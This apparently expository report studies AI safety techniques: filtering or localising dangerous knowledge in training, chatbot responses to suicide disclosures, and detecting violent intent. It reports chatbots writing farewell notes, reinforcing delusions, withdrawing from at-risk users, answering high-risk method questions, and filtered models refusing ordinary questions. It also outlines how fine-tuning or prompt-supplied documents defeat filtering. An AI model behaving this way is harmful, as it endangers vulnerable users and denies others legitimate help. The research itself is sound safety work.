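Knowledge normally spreads through a model's weights, which is probably one reason it is hard to remove later. Knowledge localisation controls which weights store a topic as the model learns it.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the developer reserves a small share of the model's parameters for the dangerous topic. Documents labelled dangerous can change only the reserved parameters. For some of the documents labelled safe, the developer switches the reserved parameters off so that the model learns to work without them. The remaining documents train the model as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

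The main advantage of this method is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. Once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same topic mostly changes those parameters too. The researchers demonstrated this with a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. If they had filtered the data instead, the model would have kept what it learned from all 144 million tokens.

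Shilov and colleagues then tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared localisation with a weak filter, which dropped biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. Localisation removed more biology than either filter and kept some of the related knowledge that the strict filter lost. It needed about 5% more compute to reach the same general ability. The table shows how much fine-tuning each model needed to regain an untreated model's knowledge of biology.

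| Method | Steps to recover biology | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU unlearning | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Localisation | 350 | 92 million |

Filtering and localisation both lasted about seven times as long as unlearning, but neither was permanent. The gap between the two filters was small, considering how much more data the strict one removed.

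*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to several topics by adding a separate module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module left the model with about as little knowledge of that subject as a model that had never trained on it. One training run produces all sixteen possible combinations of modules, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each. A company could therefore keep the virology module for a vetted vaccine laboratory and delete it for everyone else, which would be a more precise form of verified access than relaxing a classifier.

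The researchers tested models with up to 5 billion parameters. As Rathi and Radford had also found, the gap between treated and untreated models of the same size widened as the models got bigger. But the bigger treated models still predicted text about the deleted subjects better than the smaller ones did. The experiments measured only text prediction, so they don't show what a person could do with the treated models. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used the method in any Claude model.

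### Three conditions

These results suggest that removal is likely to work when the knowledge comes from a small part of the training data, can be separated from knowledge that people need, and is not required for the model to behave safely.

Filtering works better when few documents cover a topic, because every filter misses some. A filter that catches 98% of the documents on a topic lets through 100 out of 5,000, and the model may learn little from them. With 50 million documents, the same filter lets through a million and achieves almost nothing. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering worked for them because precise scientific facts come from only a small number of documents.

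Researchers disagree about whether filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data gets easier or harder as models grow. Shilov and colleagues cite work on deliberately corrupted training data, which found that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of dangerous knowledge, larger models need more accurate filters. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective with scale, and that a developer could compensate for a poor classifier by lowering its cut-off and removing more data. The filtering studies that report model size tested models of at most 6.9 billion parameters, so they can't show what happens in the largest models.

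A low cut-off works only if the developer can accept losing the harmless documents it also removes. According to Shilov and colleagues, a biology filter from *Deep Ignorance* had 98% recall but only 44% precision, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless. If the test set contained a larger share of dangerous documents than the web does, as test sets usually do, the filter's precision in real use was even lower. Removing harmless documents leaves gaps in the model's knowledge that show up later and are hard to trace back to the filter, whereas a wrongly blocked request inconveniences a particular user.

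### Weapons

Some biological weapons knowledge seems to meet all three conditions. Detailed work on making pathogens more dangerous is a tiny part of the written record, and most people never need it. A model also doesn't need this knowledge to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer others. The model that had never seen medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model given the same training, and its refusals of ordinary questions hardly rose, apparently because it could learn to refuse whatever looked unfamiliar. Models trained with document-level filtering did badly at this task and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, so the benefit depends on how the developer filters. An external classifier can keep the full knowledge because it is a separate model.

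The side effects fall on biology, as they did with Anthropic's classifiers. Removing a model's knowledge of dangerous virology tends to damage its knowledge of harmless virology, and Chen and colleagues found that chemistry and biology suffered first when their filter became too aggressive. Anthropic warns that some dual-use abilities may be impossible to separate cleanly from general knowledge. A blocking classifier can be retrained in weeks when biologists complain, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but correcting an overly strict training filter may mean training the whole model again.

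A model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt, even if that information was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer, and the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking prevented this because it disrupts the model's handling of the topic wherever the information comes from. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best protection overall, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

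A capable model can help someone use dangerous documents by explaining a paper, adapting it and finding the mistake in a failed experiment. O'Brien and colleagues therefore seem too optimistic when they suggest that the model may add little because someone who can find the right documents could simply read them. In the trial from Anthropic's risk report, people planned a biological weapon much better with an unguarded Claude model than with internet access alone. Filtering would remove only the part of this advantage that came from facts the model remembered, and the trial doesn't show how much came from those facts and how much from the model's reasoning. For a model on the developer's own servers, classifiers that also check uploaded files and search results can cover some of what filtering misses.

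Removing knowledge is less suited to conventional weapons. The users in Anthropic's cases developing a guided rocket and a drone swarm wanted help with software, and removing that knowledge would also remove ordinary engineering knowledge.

### Suicide and self-harm

A model needs to understand suicide to recognise that someone is at risk, because people often only hint at it. It learns what such hints can mean from memoirs, forum posts, novels and clinical writing about suicide, which a filter for the topic would remove from the training data.

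None of the published experiments described here removed text about suicide and then tested how the model treats people in distress. The closest evidence comes from research on toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two 2025 studies that filtered toxic and other harmful text before training. In both, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with certain prompts than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. Rathi and Radford cite earlier findings that models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognising toxicity.

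They explain the difference from medicine by saying that a model can tell medical text from other text by its unfamiliar words, while toxic remarks consist mostly of familiar words used in a hurtful way. Messages from people at risk also consist mostly of familiar words, as in "I won't be around to bother anyone."

Rathi and Radford's filtered model learned to refuse unfamiliar questions. That was a success in their experiment, but it would be a failure for suicide, because refusing someone in despair is one of the worst possible responses. The filtered models also had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another. A model with a similar gap around suicide might fail to distinguish a passing thought from a plan, or either from grief. Before refusal training, the medical models gave fluent but wrong answers, such as presenting dry lips as a possible sign of cancer, and answers that poor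 could be dangerous to someone in crisis.

A developer could instead remove only pages that encourage suicide or give instructions for it from the training data. That would leave most of the model's understanding intact, and it may be worth doing. The benefit is probably modest, because much of the information that could be misused also appears in ordinary medical and safety advice, which people need. Removing these pages also wouldn't prevent replies that are cold, evasive or too agreeable.

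### Violence

Knowledge of violence fails the first two conditions, scarcity and separability, because it appears throughout history, journalism, law, scripture and much of fiction. A model without it couldn't explain the First World War, help a novelist write a violent scene or recognise a threat. Removing it also wouldn't address the main problem, which is what a particular user intends to do.

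O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which is precise and comes from few documents, from propensities, such as a tendency to be abusive or to go along with harmful requests. They suspect that filtering can durably prevent only knowledge. When they attacked models from one of the toxicity studies, the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that toxic behaviour erased after training can also return when an attacker trains the model further.

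Filtering offensive text out of training data makes models produce less of it, but also removes much other text. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four filters that developers have used on training data. Two are word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual vocabulary, and two are classifiers for toxic or abusive language. The researchers ran them on sentences from about 100,000 web documents, and two annotators then judged 500 of the sentences. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. One classifier had flagged a plain description of how a wart is examined. The annotators' reasons for keeping text included practical information, political viewpoints and first-person testimony.

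The 88.5% is not a false-positive rate for the web as a whole, because the researchers picked the 500 sentences to include many on which the automated systems disagreed. The annotators, both linguistics students, also agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.46). Their judgements still give reason for caution about filters that rely on vocabulary.

The errors also fell unevenly. The list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. These rates cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they don't show what share of all text about each group a developer would lose. The slur list flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than those about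 cisgender people. The filters also missed text that they might have been expected to catch. Among sentences that all four had passed, one guard model classified nearly 3,000 as toxic or demeaning to a group.

None of the four filters targets violence specifically, so the audit is only indirect evidence about it. But a word list for violence would face the same difficulty with war memoirs and survivors' accounts, which far outnumber texts that teach someone to plan an attack.

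### Models that anyone can download

The case for removal is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A user can fine-tune away the model's refusals and has no reason to run the developer's classifiers. The developer can't see the conversations, ban an account or recall the copies. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* summary argues that suppressing knowledge after training is plausibly effective only where people reach the model through channels the developer monitors. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights from the start is one of the few protections that remain after the model is downloaded.

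Open-weight developers have some reason to accept the loss of biology capability, because once the full weights are public, they can't offer a more permissive version to vetted scientists and a stricter one to everyone else. Localisation could partly solve this problem. Shilov and colleagues suggest that a developer could train one model, delete the part holding the dangerous knowledge before release, and keep the complete version on its own servers for trusted users.

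Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered the training data of its open-weight model to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Outsiders know little about how well such filters work. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies are extremely secretive about their training data, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright.

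How long the protection lasts depends on how easily an attacker can find the missing material. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studied models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text and found, using only public data, that fine-tuning could reverse the filtering at relatively low cost. If an attacker can download the missing sequences for free, they avoid the expense that O'Brien and colleagues were counting on. The study recommends other safeguards, such as controls on access to the models or the data, and its researchers withheld their weights, filtered data and fine-tuning code.

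Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work in *Deep Ignorance*, has since warned against relying on filtering. In a post on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien worries that companies are treating it as a robust solution, although attackers can still fine-tune a model on relevant data or supply the documents in a prompt. O'Brien thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time, but not as models become more capable. A stronger model can do more with each document it receives, and nobody yet has a reliable way to stop an open-weight model from reasoning about a topic its user is determined to teach it.

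## Responding to people at risk of suicide or self-harm

Someone who writes about wanting to die is the person in danger, unlike someone who triggers a weapons classifier, who may be a danger to other people. The model's reply is part of what protects the person at risk, so blocking it removes that protection.

Someone who tells an AI system about suicidal thoughts may have told nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who disclosed her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. The conversations didn't prevent her death, but if the system had cut her off, she would have lost the only place where she was talking about those thoughts.

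A model can also fail by becoming distant without refusing. Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* summarises a study of the open-weight model OLMo, which became more distant as users disclosed more suicide risk. Sentio considers this withdrawal a failure, and thinks it is much harder to notice than a chatbot helping someone plan an attempt.

### What happens after a disclosure

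When someone tells a model that they keep thinking about killing themselves, the main safeguard is the model's own reply. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and shift to supportive language. The model should acknowledge what the person feels and direct them to a helpline, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the UK. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes similar training for Claude.

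OpenAI and Anthropic both run classifiers alongside their models. OpenAI's classifiers block answers that go against the model's safety training, with stronger protection for minors and for people who haven't logged in. Anthropic's self-harm classifier on claude.ai lets the conversation continue and triggers a banner with helplines from ThroughLine, whose network covers more than 170 countries. The banner also appears when someone is writing fiction about suicide or asking how to help a friend. These false positives would be harmful if the classifier blocked answers, but a novelist can ignore a banner, so Anthropic can show it often.

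OpenAI also announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the person had chosen. In its tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently. Anthropic's fallback for biology, by contrast, hands the request to a weaker model.

The remaining safeguards bring in other people, such as staff who read flagged conversations or a parent who receives an alert. These safeguards may help when a supportive reply isn't enough, but involving someone by mistake does far more harm than showing an unnecessary banner.

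### Recognising risk in a long conversation

All of these safeguards depend on noticing the risk, which gets harder as a conversation gets longer. On August 26, 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were less reliable in long exchanges because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later it might give an answer that broke its rules.

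404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide, new study finds* reported that the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, had sued OpenAI. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleges that the company's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that OpenAI neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. If that is true, the classifier detected the risk, and the failure was in how OpenAI responded to the flags.

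OpenAI denies that it caused the death. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, the company argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The two accounts could both be true on this point, since a system can repeat a hotline number after every flag without doing anything else.

By August 2026, OpenAI, Google and others faced multiple lawsuits over people who had killed themselves after discussing suicide with chatbots, and Florida had sued OpenAI, according to Axios' *Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026). In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly deceiving consumers about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, notes that the states' claims are untested.

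Anthropic's results from December 2025 show how much single-message tests can miss. The company ran three kinds of test, all without Claude's system prompt. The first used single messages, the second used whole conversations, and the third had Claude continue real conversations that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly. In the third, Claude treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes changing direction harder. The table shows how often three models responded appropriately.

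| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Whole conversation | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing an older model's conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

On single messages, Opus 4.1 scored almost as well as Opus 4.5, but in whole conversations it failed in 44% of scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 14%. Part of the drop from the first row to the second comes from stricter marking, because in whole conversations Anthropic checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing, as well as whether it refuses or reveals too much. Opus 4.5 also did better on the third test than on the second, although the third is meant to be harder, so scores from different tests aren't directly comparable. None of the models refused more than 0.075% of harmless requests, such as questions about suicide prevention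 research.

OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation relied more on outside judges. More than 170 clinicians helped the company improve GPT-5 by writing ideal replies or rating the model's. Clinicians who compared 630 responses from difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. An automated grader scored the update 91% compliant with OpenAI's policies on more than 1,000 such conversations, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5. On a new set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to cause failures, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable.

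Those long conversations seem to have been mainly requests for instructions. Judging whether a model gave instructions is easier than judging whether it comforted someone well, which may explain why the score is higher than 91%. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies, so a difference of a few points between two models that both score above 90% is weak evidence that one is better. OpenAI also chose hard cases on purpose, so its failure rates are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use.

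Someone may mention suicide in one chat and ask a worrying question in another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of risk. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In tests across several conversations, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39%. A separate set of changes improved safe responses by 50% within single long conversations. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 30% to 45% or from 60% to 90%.

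The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat someone as suicidal in unrelated conversations, although a time limit reduces that risk. Users in OpenAI's tests had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes.

Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that six models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than cases with subtler signs. The company Mpathic tested the models using 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each, designed by fifty clinicians.

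A model may miss a subtle warning sign, or it may detect several without connecting them. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) separates the two problems with a script of 25 everyday messages from a young person. In one version, the researchers add a warning sign to every fifth message. In the other, they put all five signs into message 21. A model that reacts only to the combined message has recognised the signs but failed to connect them when they were spread across the conversation.

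Clinicians don't always agree on when a conversation becomes dangerous. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), clinicians read simulated conversations and marked the turn at which risk first appeared. In the 426 conversations that more than one clinician judged unsafe, they picked the same turn in 61% and were more than one turn apart in 25%. A developer training a detector to flag risk when it first appears therefore won't always have an agreed turn to train it on.

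### Questions about methods

Withholding details about methods is hard because many kinds of questions mention suicide. A student may need national statistics, and a parent may want to know what to lock away.

RAND, an American research organisation, tested whether chatbots distinguish between suicide-related questions by level of risk. Clinicians sorted 30 questions into five levels of risk, and the researchers put each one to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* reports that none of the three directly answered any question at the highest level, while ChatGPT and Claude always answered those at the lowest. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between the levels in the middle, and were about as likely to answer a high-risk question as a very low-risk one. 404 Media reports that ChatGPT directly answered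 78% of the high-risk questions.

The chatbots treated the five levels as two, separating only the highest from the other four. The medium band in Microsoft's filter has a similar flaw, since it treats wishes and instructions alike. Gemini answered directly far less often than the other two, but that isn't clearly better, because a hotline number is a poor answer to someone who asks for a statistic.

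The test is also dated. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* notes that it covered only single-turn conversations with chatbots from late 2024. The researchers suspected that a chatbot might sometimes refuse because of a single word rather than because it recognised the risk.

### When the request looks like a writing task

The largest test of how chatbots treat people in crisis found that the worst answers have become rare. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published the test in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations, averaging about 20 messages each, between AI models and 157 invented users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The test covered 77 variants of models that eight developers had released between May 2024 and July 2026.

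Automated judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Seven of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the other seven are less clear-cut ones that Transluce identified during the work.

The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped users reach human support. The newest ones reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

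Most of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested it was about the user's own death, and some helped write farewell notes to loved ones. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models aren't good at detecting this distress and will still help with the task. Axios also reported that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply, so a model may urge someone to seek support and then write the note.

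The harm in this case comes from helping the person prepare, which the model can detect only from what they have said earlier. A farewell note contains no dangerous information, so a better filter for methods would find nothing to block, and the usual kind of safe completion would have no detail to leave out. A grader that rewards any mention of a helpline might even score the combined reply well.

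Refusing all writing about suicide would be a poor solution, since bereaved people and novelists have good reasons to write about it. Transluce treats creative writing as a grey area. If a message reads like a goodbye, the model could put the task aside and ask directly how the person is. For a novelist, this would add only one extra reply.

Most research in this field has the weakness of relying on simulated users. *The Average Patient* (2026) had language models play psychiatric patients and fill in a standard depression questionnaire. When the models were given one-line descriptions, 84% to 100% of the simulated patients reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 42% of real ones. With one set of more detailed descriptions, the figure was 32% to 72%, and with another it was at most 20%. A chatbot's measured failure rate may therefore depend heavily on how the simulated patients are described.

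Transluce took more care than most to make its simulated users realistic. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and gave it anonymised patterns to work from, and people checked samples of the results. The arrangement made Transluce partly dependent on companies it was evaluating, and it published a template of the agreements it had signed with them. Its comparison with older models is also limited, because those models were by then available only through the developer interface and may have behaved differently in the apps that people used.

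### Automatic referral or continued support

Lawmakers have concentrated on referral. Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support, to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Anthropic's published protocol for claude.ai combines referral with continued support. A classifier triggers a helpline banner, and Claude stays in the conversation and encourages the person to contact someone.

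A company can implement a referral rule cheaply, and a regulator can check it with a few test messages. The rule also covers products whose makers have taken few other precautions. HealthDay's *Companion chatbots have fewer safeguards for teens than general assistant chatbots* reports that, in a comparison focused on teenagers, general assistants gave referrals to specific resources in 73.3% of responses and companion chatbots in 11.1%. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment*, a review of 11 studies, cites a test in which 48% of commercial chatbot apps never directed suicidal users to emergency services.

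Contacting a helpline probably helps people. Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude*, which draws on ThroughLine's advice, cites consistent evidence that crisis counselling reduces distress. But Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* that only a minority of people who see a helpline number while searching online about suicide call it. People with more severe symptoms tend to be less willing to seek help. Neither the laws nor the existing safety frameworks specify what a chatbot should do when someone declines to seek help.

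Nepal and colleagues tested this with 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. Each of the 2,550 conversations opened with a clinician-written disclosure at one of three levels of severity. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the scripted user declined, for example by saying they preferred to keep talking to the chatbot. This continued until the chatbot stopped recommending help or the user had declined ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

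Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7% it came in the first reply. The leading assistants already do what the law asks of companion chatbots, so applying the same rule to them would change little. They differed greatly in how long they kept recommending help after the user refused it. Claude Opus 5.5 continued through an average of 0.01 refusals, so it nearly always stopped after the first, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94.

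Persistence in recommending help was a poor indicator of how well a chatbot looked after the user. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help but asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. GPT-5.6 Luna was nearly as persistent, with an average of 8.17 refusals, but asked about safety in 90.7% of its replies at that stage. The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was declining help.

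Less persistent chatbots were also more likely to present themselves as the person's source of support. This may comfort someone briefly, but it conflicts with suicide-prevention training for the public, which teaches people to connect the person at risk with help rather than become their main support. Newer versions were less persistent than older ones in all five pairs the researchers compared, and the reason is unknown.

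After a refusal, this training recommends finding out what is stopping the person, which almost no chatbot did. Of 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 2% asked about barriers to getting it. Someone may fear the cost, the police or a parent finding out, and a chatbot could address any of these. That seems more promising than repeating the number ten times or dropping the subject, though no trial has yet measured which response leads more people to get help.

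The chatbots adjusted somewhat to severity. The odds that a chatbot would return to the referral after the change of subject were about ten times as high when the user had expressed an intention to act as when the user had expressed a passive wish to be dead. But while the user was declining, chatbots persisted through only about 1.3 more refusals when the user had stated intent, which was far less than the difference between one chatbot and another.

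The researchers used the developer interface with no system prompt, so their results leave out Anthropic's banner. On claude.ai, the banner can provide the referral while Claude focuses on the conversation, so Claude's low persistence is less worrying there. Low persistence matters more in another company's app, where the model's reply may be the only safeguard.

### Telling someone else

A referral leaves the person at risk to decide whether to seek help. The system could also alert someone else, such as a reviewer, the police or a relative.

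In August 2025, OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private. Facebook did involve first responders over public posts and live videos. By September 2018, about a year after it began proactively detecting suicidal content, it had worked with them on more than 1,000 wellness checks (Facebook, 2018). A chatbot company that did the same might reach some people in time, but it might also teach others that they can't be honest with a chatbot either. Nobody has published figures showing which effect is larger.

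The number of people at risk also limits human review. If 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, that is 150,000 people for every 100 million users. If each person's conversations took ten minutes to read, reviewing them all would take 25,000 hours a week, or about 625 full-time reviewers, not counting false flags. A large company could afford to hire them, but strangers would then be reading some of the most private conversations people have, and most of those people would probably not want that. Review makes more sense for the small group whose risk seems immediate or keeps rising.

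For adults, the least intrusive alert is one they have agreed to beforehand. In 2025 OpenAI was considering a feature that would let people choose a contact for ChatGPT to reach in severe cases. In May 2026 it described connecting people with someone they trust as one of its crisis responses. An alert of this kind avoids many of the objections to calling the police, but it can't help someone who never sets it up or has nobody to name.

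For teenagers, the decision rests partly with a parent. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) describes notifying parents in certain high-risk situations, such as when there are signs of possible self-harm, if they have linked their account to their child's. The company launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, promising stronger protection. Pedro (2026) explains in *US watchdog warns about ChatGPT for teens* that this is a set of filters and settings for users aged 13 to 17 rather than a separate chatbot.

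Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) rates ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18. The nonprofit tested the product with more than 4,000 prompts, some before the launch and some after. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert arrived. The assessment warns that parents may trust guardrails that frequently don't work. A parent who expects an alert may take its absence as a sign that all is well, and may then pay less attention than a parent without the feature.

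Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, notes that testers were also worried by replies that invited teenagers to keep talking even in a crisis. The teen version had largely dropped the follow-up questions that chatbots use to prolong a conversation, but it kept other invitations to stay. Common Sense Media gave the teen version a failing score on three of the five severe harms it treats as red lines. Some protections worked, including the refusal of sexual roleplay.

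OpenAI disputes the findings and argues that the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work. That could be partly right. A new account has no history, and a system that looks for a pattern over weeks might not react to a single test conversation. But a parent would reasonably expect an explicit statement about suicide to be enough to trigger the safeguards.

The complaint about prolonged conversation is harder to judge, because supportive replies also keep a person talking. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* argues that chatbots are built to hold teenagers' attention instead of directing them to help. An invitation to keep talking is much easier to defend when it includes a question about safety or an offer to help the teenager tell an adult.

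### What the model does and what the app adds

Companies put most classifiers, banners and alerts in their own apps, so comparing an app with the bare model gives a rough measure of what those layers achieve. RAND's follow-up study, *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026), made this comparison. The researchers put each of the 30 graded questions to each of five chatbots 100 times in the app and 100 times through the developer interface, collecting 30,000 replies. The table shows the share that answered directly.

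| Questions | Developer interface | App |
|---|---|---|
| Very high risk | 24.8% | 4.6% |
| High risk | 80.1% | 48.4% |
| All 30 | 77.4% | 62.2% |

The apps gave about 80% fewer direct answers to the most dangerous questions than the developer interface did. Transluce, however, concluded that apps are not generally safer than the developer interface, apart from their resource banners.

The two results probably differ because the studies measured different things. Cantor and colleagues sent single questions, many of which a filter or a system prompt instruction could catch. Transluce scored behaviour over a conversation, such as reinforcing a delusion or helping with a farewell note, where a filter has much less to detect.

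Direct answers aren't always bad, either. In Cantor and colleagues' study, Claude gave the most direct answers of the five, at 78.1%, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest for safety and helpfulness in Mpathic's role plays.

Classifiers are therefore useful for the narrow task of blocking dangerous detail about methods, and for triggering milder actions such as showing a banner or switching models. The rest of the response has to come from trained behaviour, because only the model can ask a good question or notice that a short story resembles the user's own life. Trained refusals are useful in the same narrow cases as a blocking classifier, but wider use of them leads to the withdrawal that Sentio describes.

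Reviewing whole conversations and accounts provides context from earlier messages, which single-message classifiers lack. OpenAI's gains from safety summaries suggest that this context helps even without human review, because the summaries change the model's next reply. The allegations in *Raine* concern the last step, getting a flag to a person who can act on it, as does Common Sense Media's test, in which parent accounts received no alerts.

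Companies that build products on these models get the models' training but often few other protections. OpenAI has released ready-made teen policies for use with its open-weight guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies whatever written policy a developer gives it. The first six, in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), cover subjects such as graphic violence, dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals, but none is devoted to suicide or self-harm.

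## Separating violent fiction and discussion from violent intent

When someone tells a chatbot that they want to die, the safest assumption is that they mean it. But it would be absurd to assume that everyone who writes about murder intends to commit it, because people constantly write about killings they have invented, studied or seen on the news. A developer still has to find the few users who do intend to hurt someone, and they may use much the same words as everyone else.

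### How little violent words prove

ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If 5% of them mentioned killing in a given week, and 800 of those were planning a real attack, a detector that found every mention of killing would flag 45 million people, about one in 56,000 of whom would be planning an attack. The 5% and the 800 are invented, but other plausible figures would give a similar result.

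More evidence improves these odds. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the improvement:

odds of intent after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is among people planning an attack than among everyone else. If the odds that a user is planning an attack start at one in a million, a signal that is 50 times more common among planners raises them to 1 in 20,000, which is still far too low to act on. Two such signals raise the odds to 1 in 400, three to about 1 in 8, and four to about 6 to 1 in favour of intent.

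A single message rarely contains four signals, so a detector usually has to collect them over many messages. Multiplying them is also valid only if the signals are independent, and in fiction they aren't. A crime novelist asks about a weapon, a victim and an escape all for the plot, so ten violent chapters are much closer to one signal than to ten. A system that only counted violent messages would mostly flag novelists who write a lot. A different kind of evidence, such as the name of a real person or a practical question that the story has no use for, is a stronger signal.

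### The same question from three people

Three hypothetical users ask ChatGPT what the attacker in a well-known school shooting did in the month before it. One is a historian writing about the warnings the school missed. Another is a novelist whose narrator is the attacker's sister. The third has spent most nights for several weeks reading about mass shooters, has asked which of them killed the most people, and has started complaining about the pupils at a nearby school.

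The three messages are identical, so a classifier that scores single messages must treat them alike at any threshold. A model that has the whole conversation can do better, because the historian has pasted in a draft chapter and the novelist has been discussing the sister. But the fixated user may have asked the question in a new chat with nothing else in it, and then only the account's history shows the fixation.

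The user's history can also be misleading. A historian of school shootings may ask about a different attacker every night, just as a fixated user does. The main difference is that the fixated user also complains about a real school, and those complaints may reflect only a bad week.

OpenAI has some evidence that earlier chats help. After it introduced safety summaries and related training, safe responses in cases of harm to others improved by 52% in tests across several conversations and by 16% in tests within single long conversations. For suicide and self-harm, the gain was larger within a single conversation. Evidence of violent intent may therefore be more scattered across chats than evidence of suicide risk, but this is a weak inference because the tests used different scenarios and OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates.

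### From a refusal to a call to the police

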